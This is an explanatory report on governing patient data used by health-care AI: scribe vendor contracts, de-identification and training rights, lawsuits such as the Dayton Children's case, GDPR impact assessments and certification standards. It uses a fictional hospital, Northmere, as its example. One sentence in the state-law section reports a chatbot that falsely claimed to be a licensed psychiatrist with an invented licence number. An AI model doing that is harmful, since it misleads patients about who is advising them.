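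An Ohio hospital has to negotiate for the right to audit an AI vendor. *AI Governance in Health Care*, a guide from the US law firm Baker Donelson, recommends that hospitals seek this right, along with a duty for the vendor to cooperate after incidents, indemnities for privacy failures, and the power to pause or reverse an update. The firm also notes that most vendor agreements make the hospital responsible for getting patients' consent.

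### How a vendor gains the right to train

Under HIPAA, the scribe company can acquire Northmere's consultations for its own use in four steps:

1. HIPAA forbids a business associate to use protected health information except as its contract permits. In HHS's view this includes de-identifying it.
2. The contract permits de-identification, perhaps in a sentence among the definitions.
3. The vendor removes the identifiers. It picks the method and, if it wants an expert determination, hires the expert.
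4. The result is no longer protected health information. The limits on use, subcontractors and deletion stop applying, and the vendor can train on the data, keep them or sell them.

Suppose the scribe records 600 consultations a day, 250 days a year, under a three-year contract. The vendor will have 450,000 transcripts. At the leak rate worked out earlier for clinical notes, about 22,000 of them will still contain at least one identifier after cleaning. When the contract ends, the vendor deletes the audio and the original transcripts and certifies that it has done so. It keeps the cleaned copies, and Northmere may never learn how well the cleaning worked.

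This route is harder in Europe because anonymising personal data counts as processing. A vendor that anonymises recordings for its own products therefore becomes a controller, as it would if it trained on them directly. Under 2022 guidance from France's CNIL, a processor may reuse data if the controller first checks that the specific new use is compatible with the original purpose, then agrees in writing. General permission given in advance is not enough. In Leeds, the duty of confidentiality also applies, and building a company's product is not part of the patient's own care.

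Both versions below are invented, but the weak one would not look out of place in a standard agreement.

| Subject | Weak wording | Strong wording |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The Vendor may use Customer Data to provide, maintain and improve its products. | The Vendor may use recordings, transcripts, drafts, corrections and logs only to produce notes for Northmere. |
| De-identified data | The Vendor may de-identify Customer Data and use the result for any lawful purpose. | The Vendor may not de-identify or aggregate these data, or derive other data from them, for its own use. |
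| Training | No clause | The Vendor may not train or tune any model on these data unless Northmere signs a schedule naming the model, the data, the permission patients gave and an end date. |
| Subcontractors | The Vendor may engage subcontractors. | The Vendor may use only the subcontractors listed, on these terms, and gives 30 days' notice of any change. |
| Deletion | The Vendor will keep Customer Data as its business requires. | The Vendor deletes audio within 30 days of the doctor's signature unless Northmere orders it to keep a recording, and everything else within 30 days of the contract's end. |
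| Breach | The Vendor will report breaches within 60 days. | The Vendor reports a breach within 24 hours of discovering it and names the patients as soon as it can. |
| Audit | The Vendor will supply its latest security certificate on request. | Northmere may inspect the Vendor's systems and training records once a year and after any breach. |

The strong version needs to ban de-identification as well as training. Otherwise the vendor could de-identify the transcripts, argue that they were no longer Northmere's data, and train on them. The deletion clause lets Northmere keep a recording because patients have begun to ask for them. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* describes one patient's legal fight over the audio of a telehealth visit as a possible sign of litigation to come.

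### What vendors state publicly, and their case for training

Hospitals' contracts with AI vendors are rarely public, so a vendor's published terms show its general position rather than what any one hospital agreed to. Microsoft, which sells the AI scribe Dragon Copilot, has promised in its general terms for online services not to train generative foundation models on customer data without the customer's instructions. This is a meaningful limit, but "foundation models" may not include a smaller speech-recognition model. A hospital should also check that the promise covers de-identified copies and the scribe itself.

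Abridge, another leading scribe company, has said in press releases that its technology is built on a dataset derived from more than 1.5 million medical encounters. That description leaves out whose encounters they were and on what terms the company got them. Nabla, a French competitor, told the Associated Press in 2024 that it erased the original audio for data safety. This protects patients from a leak of recordings, but nobody can then check a disputed note against what the patient said.

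Epic has been the most open about training AI on patient data. Hospitals that choose to contribute records to its Cosmos database can use the pooled data for their own research. In 2025 Epic and its research partners reported training a family of models on de-identified Cosmos records from 118 million patients to predict a patient's next medical events. The arrangement is between Epic and the hospitals, and patients have no say unless their hospital asks them.

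Vendors argue that they cannot improve their products without real patient data, and the evidence on speech recognition supports them. In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford tested five leading companies' speech-recognition systems and found that they got about 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The researchers recommended training on more varied speech. Acted consultations are a poor substitute for real ones. ACI-Bench, a public test set for software that writes visit notes, contains 207 role-played visits, which cannot cover many accents, drug names or interruptions by a crying child. If every hospital refused to share data, the patients whom this software misunderstands today would probably suffer most.

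The argument shows that vendors need some real recordings, but not that they need all of them or need them indefinitely. Northmere could agree to let the vendor train on 5,000 consultations, chosen to include the accents that proved hardest in its local validation, from patients who had consented to training separately from recording. The vendor would test the finished model for leakage, report error rates by group, and give Northmere the improved version at no extra charge. A price cut needs more care, because a discount given in return for identifiable recordings may count as payment under HIPAA's ban on selling patient data.

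### The suit against Dayton Children's Hospital

In late November 2026, a mother sued Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio over its use of Abridge, an AI recording tool. WHIO's *Dayton Children's Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026) describes the federal complaint, filed as Jane Doe. She claims that the hospital recorded her children's visits without meaningful informed consent, and that nobody told the family the tool was "listening, capturing, and preserving every word spoken in the room". Her two children had received mental health care there, and the family had used the emergency department.

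*Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) reports the complaint's allegations that recordings went to Abridge's own servers, that the company used them to improve its products, and that the hospital did not properly tell parents about this. The suit seeks damages and an order barring the hospital from using the tool. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations and says it uses secure, HIPAA-compliant technology. It declined to discuss the details of a pending case.

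The hospital is right that using a scribe without asking patients can comply with HIPAA, because a hospital may use a business associate to help write its notes. The claim about training depends instead on what the contract allowed and what Abridge did with the audio.

The case is at its first stage, and no court has ruled on the allegations. WHIO reports only that the mother filed a class action, meaning that she asks to represent other families. Van Alstin writes that the case "has been awarded class-action status", which is almost certainly a mistake. In US federal courts, a judge must first certify the class after deciding, among other things, that the families' claims have enough in common, and this usually takes many months. The common facts may also be disputed. The complaint alleges that every clinic had adopted Abridge by May 2025, while a local report from about that time said that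 a quarter of the hospital's providers used it.

### Recording claims and training claims

The earlier cases mostly concern recording. In *Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare*, filed in San Diego in November 2025, a patient alleges that a clinic recorded him with Abridge without asking and that his medical note falsely stated he had agreed. He estimates that Sharp recorded more than 100,000 patients. California law allows $5,000 for each unlawful recording, so a certified class could in principle claim $500 million. *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, in Illinois, is about AI that analysed patients' phone calls to a dental chain, although Baker Donelson groups it with the scribe cases. The firm describes both as putative class actions, so no judge had certified a class.

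A more recent suit in Pittsburgh alleges that health-care providers' use of AI violates Pennsylvania's wiretapping law, according to *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026). The report's subjects include Abridge, Allegheny Health Network and its parent, Highmark Health. Medical Daily's *AI Scribes Are Now Recording Millions of Doctor Visits* (2026) cites a Medscape investigation in June that found widespread failures to get consent.

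| | Recording claim | Training claim |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged wrong | The software listened without permission | The vendor used the conversation for its own products |
| Main law | State wiretapping and recording laws | Medical confidentiality, privacy and contract law |
| Key evidence | What staff told the people in the room | The contract and the vendor's training records |
| Remedy for the hospital | Ask everyone present before recording | Ban training, or ask about it separately |

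The outcome of a legal claim over a recorded conversation can depend on the state. California and Pennsylvania generally require everyone in a private conversation to agree to a recording. In Ohio and under federal law, one person's agreement is usually enough, so the clinician's consent may defeat an Ohio patient's claim unless the recording was made for a wrongful purpose. Ohio patients have a stronger basis for objecting to disclosure, because in *Biddle v. Warren General Hospital* (1999) the state's supreme court let patients sue a hospital for sharing their medical information without permission.

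A contract clause on training can also strengthen a lawsuit over recording. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge in California let a suit over AI that monitored customer-service calls go ahead because Google allegedly could use the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it did. Other judges have required evidence of actual use. If the *Ambriz* view spreads, a hospital that signs a contract with the weak wording may be more likely to be sued, even if the vendor never trains on patient visits.

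Some states are writing consent to scribes into law. Baker Donelson reports that Maine requires mental health professionals to get a patient's consent before using one, and that from January 2027 Arizona will require documented informed consent before services that involve AI. Northmere's staff should ask patients and any relatives in the room for consent aloud before each recording, and write down the answer themselves instead of letting the scribe draft that line. Cleveland's hospitals say that scribes give doctors more time with patients (Hack, 2026, *What AI scribes mean for Cleveland patients*), and asking for consent takes perhaps fifteen seconds of that time.

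### Data abroad, and vendors that change hands

HIPAA does not prohibit vendors from storing records in another country, although some state contracts do. Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has restricted deals that give people or companies linked to six countries, including China and Russia, access to health data on more than 10,000 Americans. The rule also covers de-identified data, so Northmere cannot avoid it by removing names.

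When a support engineer in Ohio opens a recording stored in Lyon, this counts as a transfer of data abroad under the GDPR. For such transfers, Northmere can rely on an EU decision that the destination protects data adequately, or on standard contract clauses that the European Commission has approved. The adequacy decision for the US covers only companies that have signed up to the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. The EU's General Court upheld that decision in September 2025, and the challenger appealed. France also requires outside companies that host health records to hold a special certificate, and the current standard for that certificate requires them to keep the records in the European Economic Area. The UK has its own list of approved countries and its own contract clauses.

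If another company buys the scribe vendor, it takes over the contract and its limits on identifiable data. If the contract lacks the strong wording, the buyer also acquires de-identified transcripts that it can use as it likes. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025, its data on about 15 million customers were among its main assets. A nonprofit led by its co-founder bought the business for $305 million and promised to honour the existing privacy policy, but the customers had no vote on who bought it.

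A vendor that collapses may have no staff left to delete patient data. Northmere's best protection is to make sure the vendor holds little data at any time, which is another reason for the 30-day limit on audio. The contract should also require notice of a planned sale of the vendor, let Northmere leave without a penalty if the sale happens, and extend the ban on training to any buyer.

### Data that patients hand over themselves

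None of these terms apply when Anna Reyes pastes her own discharge letter into a chatbot. The chatbot's maker is not working for Northmere, so in Ohio HIPAA does not bind it, and what it may do with the letter depends mostly on its terms of service. By 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were both training on consumers' conversations unless the user opted out, though neither trained on business customers' data by default. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space for medical questions and records, in January 2026, it promised not to train its foundation models on conversations there. That promise does not cover medical questions asked in ordinary chats. In Lyon and Leeds the company is a controller under the GDPR and will usually need explicit consent to use health data.

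HHS has made it easier for patients to move their records to apps by changing the HIPAA Privacy Rule. The final rule came out on 19 November 2026 and takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to GAO. Pennic (2026) reports in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* that hospitals must answer a request for records within 15 calendar days instead of 30, with one possible extension of up to 30 days. The rule also defines a "personal health application" as an app that the consumer directs and that neither a hospital nor its business associate manages.

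Gayed (2026) explains in *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* that hospitals may not charge patients for getting electronic records through a portal or such an app, or demand burdensome proof of identity when an easier check is feasible. Gayed gives the compliance date as 19 July 2027. Hospitals get extra time to amend their business associate agreements, and Northmere could replace the weak scribe wording when it renegotiates its own.

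Paula Stannard, who runs the HHS office responsible for HIPAA, said she was "convinced" that the rule would improve data sharing and the coordination of care (Hughes, 2026, *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*). Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients' access through personal health apps* (2026) reports that two speakers at an industry conference welcomed the rule and pressed for records that AI can use. Faster access will help patients who want a second opinion or are changing doctors, but it will also move more records outside HIPAA's protection. Within two weeks, a company could have the records of Reyes's whole six-day admission, including notes she has never read. Under long-standing HHS guidance, Northmere cannot refuse her request on the grounds that it distrusts the app, and it is not liable for what the app's maker later does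 with the records.

### What protects the data outside HIPAA

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that mislead people about their health data or treat them unfairly. In July 2026, the FTC, California and Utah sued the telehealth company Hims & Hers. The FTC alleges that the company shared customers' health information with advertising platforms such as Meta and Snap after promising to protect their privacy. The case relies on general consumer-protection law rather than a health-privacy statute (Morgan Lewis, *FTC and State Enforcement Action Highlights Expanding Privacy Risks*, 2026). Such a case would be harder to bring against an app maker that stated plainly that it would train on all its users' data and then did so.

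The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule requires makers of personal health records that HIPAA does not cover to tell users about breaches. The FTC's *Statement of the Commission On Breaches by Health Apps* (2021) interpreted these records to include any app that can draw data from several sources, and counted disclosure without the user's authorisation as a breach. The agency wrote the same position into the rule itself in 2024, according to Carlton Fields' *4 Tips for Health Tech Apps*, and the FTC's *Rescission of Policy Statement* gives this as one reason for withdrawing the 2021 statement on 9 September 2026. The duty therefore remains, although CyberScoop's *FTC rescinds policy statement requiring health apps to notify customers* could lead readers to think it has ended.

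Apps must therefore still report breaches. The rule probably covers a chatbot that can connect to medical records, but it is less certain to cover one that only receives what the user types. Training on a user's data would count as a breach only if the user had not authorised it, and many users will have authorised it by accepting the terms.

State laws fill some of the gaps. Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force since 2024, requires consent for collecting health data beyond what a requested service needs, and lets people sue over violations. Nevada has a similar law without the right to sue, and California extends its medical confidentiality law to some health apps. States also use older powers, as when Pennsylvania sued the chatbot company Character.AI after one of its chatbots claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave an invented licence number.

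On 4 August 2026 a Senate committee approved the Health Information Privacy Reform Act, which would create HIPAA-like rules for data from apps and wearable devices. The bill now goes to the full Senate (Johnson, 2026, *Bill Seeking HIPAA-like Protections for Consumer Health Data Advanced by Senate Committee*). The amended text would also have HHS decide how much patient information counts as the minimum necessary for training an AI model, according to *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA*, a blog post by the health-data software company Sahha. The committee removed a requirement that apps tell users HIPAA does not protect their data.

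When Reyes asks to send her record to an app, Northmere's portal could show her a short message before she confirms. It could say that the company running the app does not have to follow the health privacy law that binds the hospital, and suggest that she check whether the company trains AI on her records and whether she can delete them. The message must not delay the transfer or read as a refusal, and she can still send the record.

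## How is a policy checked against privacy law and clinical practice?

An organisation can check its data-governance policy by comparing it with each legal duty and then watching whether staff can follow it at work. Northmere's privacy officer could do most of the comparison at a desk. The rest of the check requires a nurse or doctor from the wards, because a clause can comply with the law and still be impractical during a night shift.

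### Clause by clause

The comparison has four steps:

1. List each duty with its source, such as the 72-hour breach report in Article 33 of the GDPR. Ohio, Lyon and Leeds each need their own list.
2. Find the clause that meets the duty. A duty without a clause is a gap.
3. Find evidence that staff follow the clause, such as logs, register entries, signed contracts or a sample of records. A form confirming that a doctor has read the policy proves only that she signed the form.
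4. Record what is missing, who will repair it and by when.

A check that stops after the second step is quick, but the document it produces can be falsely reassuring. Weill Cornell would have passed that step, because a written rule already forbade the uploads that went unnoticed for eleven weeks.

For five clauses of Northmere's policy, the tests might look like this.

| Clause | Legal test | Bedside test |
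|---|---|---|
| Training use: analysts train only for a registered purpose and leave out people who objected | Does each model's legal ground fit its present use? Are 20 recent objectors missing from the latest datasets? | Can a nurse record a patient's objection on the ward in two minutes? |
| De-identification: no dataset leaves without a named method, error rate and recipient | Do the last five releases have complete entries, with an expert's report where Ohio relied on one? | If a researcher spots a dangerous finding, can a doctor reach the patient that day? |
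| Vendor reuse: the scribe company may not train on consultations or de-identify them for itself | Do the signed contract and its definitions rule out every other use? | Can a doctor correctly answer "What happens to my recording?" |
| Staff tools: patient information goes only into approved tools | Does an agreement cover the exact version that staff use? | Does the approved tool open on a ward computer at night? |
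| Incident reporting: staff report disclosures and wrong AI outputs at once | Would a report made on a Friday evening reach the privacy officer in time? | Can a nurse file a report in two minutes, and does anyone reply? |

Checking vendor reuse against privacy law is mainly a matter of careful reading. Morgan Lewis' *Healthcare AI Deployment* (2026) recommends that business associate agreements clearly describe permitted access and use, and that organisations map how data enter, move through and leave an AI system. A map of the AI scribe would show that doctors' corrections go to the vendor along with the audio, so a contract that restricts only "recordings" would not cover them.

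Suppose Northmere's first check produced these results.

| Clause | Evidence | Gap and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Training use | 2 of 20 objectors were still in the bed forecast's data | Analysts had reused an old file; rebuild the dataset by January |
| De-identification | 4 of 5 entries were complete | One had no re-test date; the data team adds it this week |
| Vendor reuse | The contract was sound, but 7 of 10 doctors gave a wrong answer | Put a one-sentence answer on the scribe's start screen |
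| Staff tools | The filter blocked 31 uploads in a month, 24 of them at night | Nobody resets passwords for the approved tool after 8 p.m.; extend the help desk's hours |
| Incident reporting | Someone opened Friday's 7 p.m. test report at 9 a.m. on Monday | Add a weekend rota |

Two objectors out of 20 are enough to prove that the fault exists, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 30%. Analysts should therefore search the dataset for every objector, which the manifests make easy.

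A purely legal check would have passed the staff-tools clause, because the contract covered the right version and the rule was clear. It would also have passed the incident clause, even though the test report waited 62 hours. If the 72-hour notification period began with the nurse's report, that delay would leave a European site only ten hours to notify the regulator.

### The impact assessment under GDPR Article 35

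A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) covers one project before it starts, rather than a whole policy as a clause check does. Article 35 of the GDPR requires a DPIA where processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and gives large-scale use of health data as an example. The sepsis model in Lyon clearly needs one, and the UK's version of the rule imposes the same requirement in Leeds.

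In April the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) published a common form, EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), for consultation until 9 June, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation* (2026). The form follows the content that Article 35(7) already requires, as Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA template* explains, so hospitals can use the draft as a guide. For the sepsis model, the work would go like this:

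1. **Description.** The team lists every item of data, the purposes, any secondary uses, and each stage from collection to deletion.
2. **Lawfulness and data quality.** The team enters the legal grounds under Articles 6 and 9, then justifies every item, its recipients and how long the hospital will keep it. It also sets a quality measure for each item, so the results of the dataset's acceptance test belong here.
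3. **Necessity and proportionality.** The team describes how the project could harm patients even if everything worked as designed. It then shows that no less intrusive method would do.
4. **Accidents and attacks.** The team considers at least unauthorised access, unwanted changes and loss of data, and plans further safeguards. The script that divided lactate readings by nine is an unwanted change.
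5. **Advice.** The data protection officer comments, and so, where appropriate, do patients or their representatives.
6. **Decision.** The hospital approves the project, approves it with conditions, rejects it or refers it to the regulator, the four outcomes that Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board opened consultation on template* lists.

The third stage is the hardest to do honestly. Nurses can already use a published chart to score a patient's risk from a few vital signs, without a model trained on patient records. Northmere should compare its model with that chart on the same admissions. If the model finds only a few more cases, the argument for copying the records of 188,000 admissions is much weaker.

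If a high risk remains despite the safeguards, Article 36 requires the hospital to consult the regulator before it starts the processing. The regulator has up to eight weeks to reply and can extend this by six. Under the EDPB's form, a change in the processing is also a reason for a new assessment, so Northmere should have done one when analysts fine-tuned the sepsis model to make intensive-care forecasts.

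The HIPAA risk analysis described under security sounds similar but has a much narrower purpose.

| | GDPR impact assessment | HIPAA risk analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Projects likely to put people at high risk | All electronic protected health information |
| Timing | Before the project starts, and again if the risk changes | Continuing, with no fixed interval |
| Harms considered | Any harm to people's rights, including unfair treatment by a system that works as designed | Loss of confidentiality, accuracy or availability of the data |
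| Necessity | The hospital must justify the project | Outside the analysis |
| People consulted | Data protection officer and, where appropriate, patients | Nobody in particular |
| Regulator | Must hear about a high risk that remains | May ask for the analysis later |

The cost-based software that Obermeyer's team studied could have passed a HIPAA risk analysis, because the claims data may have been secure even though the software ranked Black patients too low. An impact assessment might also have missed the problem, but it would at least have required someone to write down how the ranking could harm people. Northmere's Ohio site could add the third stage of the European form to its own analysis in a few pages.

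### The guidance, the certificates and the toolkit

Hospitals can also measure themselves against outside standards. Ordinary accreditation is a weak substitute for standards written for AI. *How hospital accreditation requirements bridge enablers for AI readiness* compares Brazil's accreditation manual with the conditions hospitals need for AI, and acknowledges that such standards were not designed for AI. Four newer standards matter most for Northmere.

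| Standard | Status | What it covers | Consent | Data quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance, September 2025 | Voluntary | Seven elements that hospitals apply themselves | One sentence | Representative, current data, with no thresholds |
| Joint Commission AI certification, 2026 | Voluntary | A hospital's processes in five areas | Not a separate area | Part of data management |
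| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | An organisation's system for managing AI | Left to the applicable law | The organisation sets its own requirements |
| NHS toolkit | Compulsory for access to NHS patient data | Security and handling of information | Tested in some detail | Clinical coding |

The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance has seven elements: policies and governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security and data-use protections, quality monitoring, blinded reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. It is most useful on data that leave the hospital. It recommends that agreements define permitted uses, limit the data sent to the minimum needed, forbid re-identification, bind subcontractors and reserve a right to audit. It also recommends contractual limits on de-identified data.

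Joint Commission and CHAI say far less about consent, which hospitals should obtain "where and when relevant". They don't explain when that is. On data quality, they advise hospitals to find out whether developers used representative data and tested the tool on the local population. They also state that the guidance is not meant to direct AI development, so a hospital that trains its own sepsis model gets little help with the records it trains on.

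*Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, describes the guidance as non-binding. The law firm Baker Donelson nevertheless discusses it under the heading "A New Standard of Care". If courts came to treat it as one, a hospital that ignored the guidance could find it harder to defend a negligence claim.

CHAI followed the guidance on 27 May 2026 with free playbooks that cover eight domains and drew on more than 150 health AI leaders (CHAI (2026)). The Joint Commission launched its certification days later. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* lists the certification's five areas as governance, data management, reduction of risk and bias, monitoring and validation, and transparency and training. Organisations that the Joint Commission does not accredit may apply.

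Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), New Jersey's largest health network, announced on 29 July that it was the first to earn the certificate. The announcement describes the network's oversight, training and monitoring. The certificate does not cover how well AI tools perform, and the announcement includes no figures on this.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Before certifying an organisation, an outside body checks that it has AI policies and objectives, assesses risks, and arranges human oversight. According to *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, the standard provides a procedure without answering hard ethical questions. The standard's annex covers the quality and provenance of data, but each organisation decides what quality it needs, so two hospitals with very different thresholds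 for missing lactate results could both be certified.

Such a certificate is limited in scope. SGS's *Sorsix Achieves a Double First with ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026) concerns a company that supplies health-record systems, and the company's certificate does not cover the hospitals that use them. LRQA's *Emirates Health Services becomes the first organisation to be assessed* describes a public health provider that wanted its radiology AI to reach 99% accuracy. An assessment of the provider's management system could show that it had a way of pursuing that target, but not that the software met it.

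### What NHS assessors look for

Every organisation with access to NHS patient data and systems must assess itself against NHS England's *Data Security and Protection Toolkit*. Those that fail to submit a return may face enforcement action, including fines (NHS England's *DAPB0086 Data Security and Protection Toolkit*).

Large NHS organisations rated themselves on 47 outcomes in the 2024–25 edition of the Data Security and Protection Toolkit (DSPT). Those falling short could agree a funded, dated improvement plan and receive the status "Approaching Standards" (NHS England's *Data Security and Protection Toolkit 2024-25 for large NHS Organisations*). Independent assessors then report on the organisation's overall risk and on how truthful its self-assessment is, under NHS England's *Guide for CAF-aligned DSPT independent assessors*. The current edition is due by 30 June 2027 (NHS England's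 *Outcomes, Assertions and Evidence items for the Data Security and Protection Toolkit* (2026)), and requirements will tighten each year until 2030 (NHS England's *Board and executive assurance*).

NHS England's *Cyber Assessment Framework–aligned Data Security and Protection Toolkit* (2025) goes much further on consent than the American guidance. Assessors check that staff know when they can rely on implied consent and when they must ask. They also sample up to three entries in the hospital's register to see whether it has recorded the national data opt-out. They inspect a log of requests for information outside direct care, which includes each decision, who is responsible for it and its lawful basis. In Leeds, these checks could catch doctors labelling old charts for the sepsis project without consent or section 251 support.

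The same part of the toolkit has no outcome for AI training, so an assessor would consider the sepsis model only as another use of data outside direct care. Its data-quality check tests whether clinical coding follows national standards, so Northmere's codes could pass while every emergency lactate reading was wrong by a factor of nine. NHS England's *Overview of the CAF-aligned DSPT* acknowledges that the toolkit covers only some legal duties.

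### Why security gets more attention than consent and quality

These standards often have gaps. In *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 frameworks for governing AI in health systems. Of these, 14 covered data security, 11 covered forms of consent and only six covered data quality. None of the eight international or national frameworks covered data quality. Of the eight written for single organisations, five covered security, four covered quality and two recognised the role of consent.

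Alami and colleagues conclude that data security overshadows data quality. Their counts show what the frameworks omit, but not that attention to security caused the omissions. A simpler explanation is that security teams already have laws, budgets and published controls to copy, while there is no agreed limit on missing data such as breathing rates. The review also covers published frameworks rather than hospitals' own policies, and it excludes documents in languages such as Chinese and German.

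The frameworks' scores for practicality are more worrying. On a seven-point scale, 17 of the 19 scored three or less for whether an organisation could put them into practice, and 14 scored three or less for the methods used to develop them. The review's "high quality" label is also generous, because it divides the frameworks into thirds and places any above 51% in the top group.

Stokes and Houser's five-element framework has the same bias. It adapts the compliance model of the US health department's Inspector General and covers policies, leadership, staff training, auditing, and incident response. In its practical examples, qualified coders would confirm the billing codes that software suggests before a claim goes out, and staff might audit differences between suggested and final codes every quarter. Auditing includes validating data sources, but none of the five elements concerns patients'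 consent. Northmere could use the framework to organise its HIPAA work but would still need its own clauses on objections and acceptance tests.

### Can staff follow the rule during a shift?

Staff work around rules that ignore how a ward works. In 2008 Koppel and colleagues studied hospital systems that require nurses to scan a patient's wristband before giving medicine. They identified 15 kinds of workaround, including copies of patients' barcodes stuck to carts and doorframes, and 31 causes, such as unreadable wristbands and dead batteries. Nurses overrode alerts for 10.3% of the medications they charted, though nearly all must have known the rule.

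AI policies can create the same problem. Suppose Northmere requires nurses to document their response to every sepsis score. A nurse with six patients would make 72 entries in a 12-hour shift, which would take over an hour at one minute each. Most nurses would soon click through the form, and the log would misleadingly show perfect compliance. If the rule covered only alerts, she might make two or three meaningful entries. The people drafting the policy should follow a nurse through a night shift with the draft before the committee approves it.

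Compliance figures, including the surveys and upload logs described earlier, need the same scepticism. Northmere would learn more by comparing each ward's use of the approved tool with its blocked uploads. If a ward has neither, its staff are probably using AI tools on their phones.

The policy should make local validation a condition of use and give someone the authority to refuse a launch. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Hospital Quality Management, Patient Safety* (Marathe, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies and found that local validation and continued monitoring were consistent prerequisites for safe use. One of the studies, on diagnostic imaging in Sweden, found vendors' validation insufficient for local safety. Much of the empirical evidence came from single hospitals, so the review supports the principle of local validation better than any particular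 method.

Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that, in a 2023 survey, 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, only 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to test.

Clinicians also need a way to report problems before they cause serious harm. Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to treat unsafe recommendations, biased outputs and sudden drops in performance as patient safety events and report them through their existing system. They also recommend sharing such events confidentially with an independent body so other hospitals can learn of them. A nurse who reports that sepsis scores look too low should hear within days what the analysts found, or she will probably not report the next problem.

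Voluntary reports will never be complete. Marathe and colleagues describe a study of three US centres in which software that read surgical notes found 670 complications and the conventional database found 611, with less than 30% overlap between the two. Northmere should therefore compare staff reports with the findings of its twice-yearly chart reviews.

### The committee's workload

Every check takes time from people who have other jobs. Six of the frameworks that Alami and colleagues reviewed list resources such as money, infrastructure and time as obstacles, and three of those written for organisations mention the continuing demands of monitoring. Published examples suggest that thorough review is slow. In 2024, Callahan and colleagues at Stanford described an assessment process they had applied to six AI tools, two of which had moved on to planning and implementation.

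Sorting proposals by risk keeps the review workload manageable. Alami and colleagues describe a system by Bedoya and others in which an algorithm may receive anything from a full committee evaluation to no further review.

| Level of review | Proposals | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review: the tool influences treatment | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| Short review: it handles patient data but does not guide treatment | 20 | 8 | 160 |
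| Register entry only: no patient data | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| **Total** | **60** | | **590** |

Fully reviewing all 60 proposals would take 2,400 hours, more than one person's working year. Sorting them by risk first cuts this by three-quarters, but a sorting mistake could leave a risky proposal without full review. The committee should re-examine a few of the proposals rated lowest-risk every three months, because a scheduling tool can begin to affect treatment once staff use it to decide who gets the next bed.

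### Can software check a policy against the law?

Software can already do part of this check. In 2023 Cejas and colleagues tested a program that checks contracts with data processors against the GDPR. In 30 real contracts, it found 618 of the 750 violations (about 82%) and raised 76 false alarms (about 11% of its warnings).

That program predates current language models. Tang and colleagues tried an early version of ChatGPT and GPT-4 on website privacy policies the same year. The models sorted passages into the right category 97% of the time on one dataset and 87% of the time on another, which was based on GDPR requirements. Sorting a clause is easier than deciding whether it is lawful. In 2024 Magesh and colleagues at Stanford found that commercial legal research tools built on language models gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. Today's models are much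 stronger and probably make fewer errors, but a hospital should not assume they make none.

Northmere can use its own policy to measure the model's error rate. The privacy officer makes a copy, deletes five clauses and weakens five others, then asks the model to list every duty with the exact clause that meets it. If the model catches nine of the ten faults, the officer has a rough idea of how far to trust it. A lawyer still reads the clauses the model has passed, because a missed violation does more harm than a false alarm.

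Software can also help to find evidence of practice. Marathe and colleagues describe a program that searched radiology reports for critical findings that needed urgent communication. It found 69 of 75 and correctly excluded 99% of the reports without one. A similar search could find notes where the scribe's draft mentions a relative's illness. Staff could then check whether doctors delete such remarks, which they could not learn from the policy.

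### Can small hospitals afford this, and do certificates prove anything?

Small providers have fewer people to do these checks and less power to demand answers from vendors. A slide deck from CHCANYS, which represents community health centres in New York State, lists small or stretched compliance teams, limited data infrastructure and weak bargaining power among the centres' difficulties. It points to CHAI's free worksheets, registers and checklists, which small organisations can adapt. Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to use their existing quality and safety teams and to scale monitoring to the setting.

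These replies address the work of writing a policy better than the work of testing one. A 25-bed hospital that sees 30 sepsis cases a year would need more than three years to collect the 100 cases that Northmere's acceptance test requires, and a template would not shorten that. Several small hospitals could pool their results, or buy only tools that a larger neighbour has tested on similar patients. They would still need to run the tool silently for a while to check that their own records feed into it correctly. A hospital that cannot do this should not use the tool.

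Some evidence supports the complaint that certificates measure paperwork. Joint Commission's *Responsible Use of Health Data Certification Review Process Guide* (2025) describes the review for an older certificate, which covers secondary use of data. One reviewer spends one day on a video call with the hospital, going through six policies, looking at staff files, and discussing figures on security monitoring and the re-evaluation of datasets. The hospital gets 30 days' notice of its first review. Such a review could confirm that Northmere has a sound rule on de-identification, but it could easily miss that the night staff are locked out of the approved chatbot. The newer AI certificate may involve a more demanding review.

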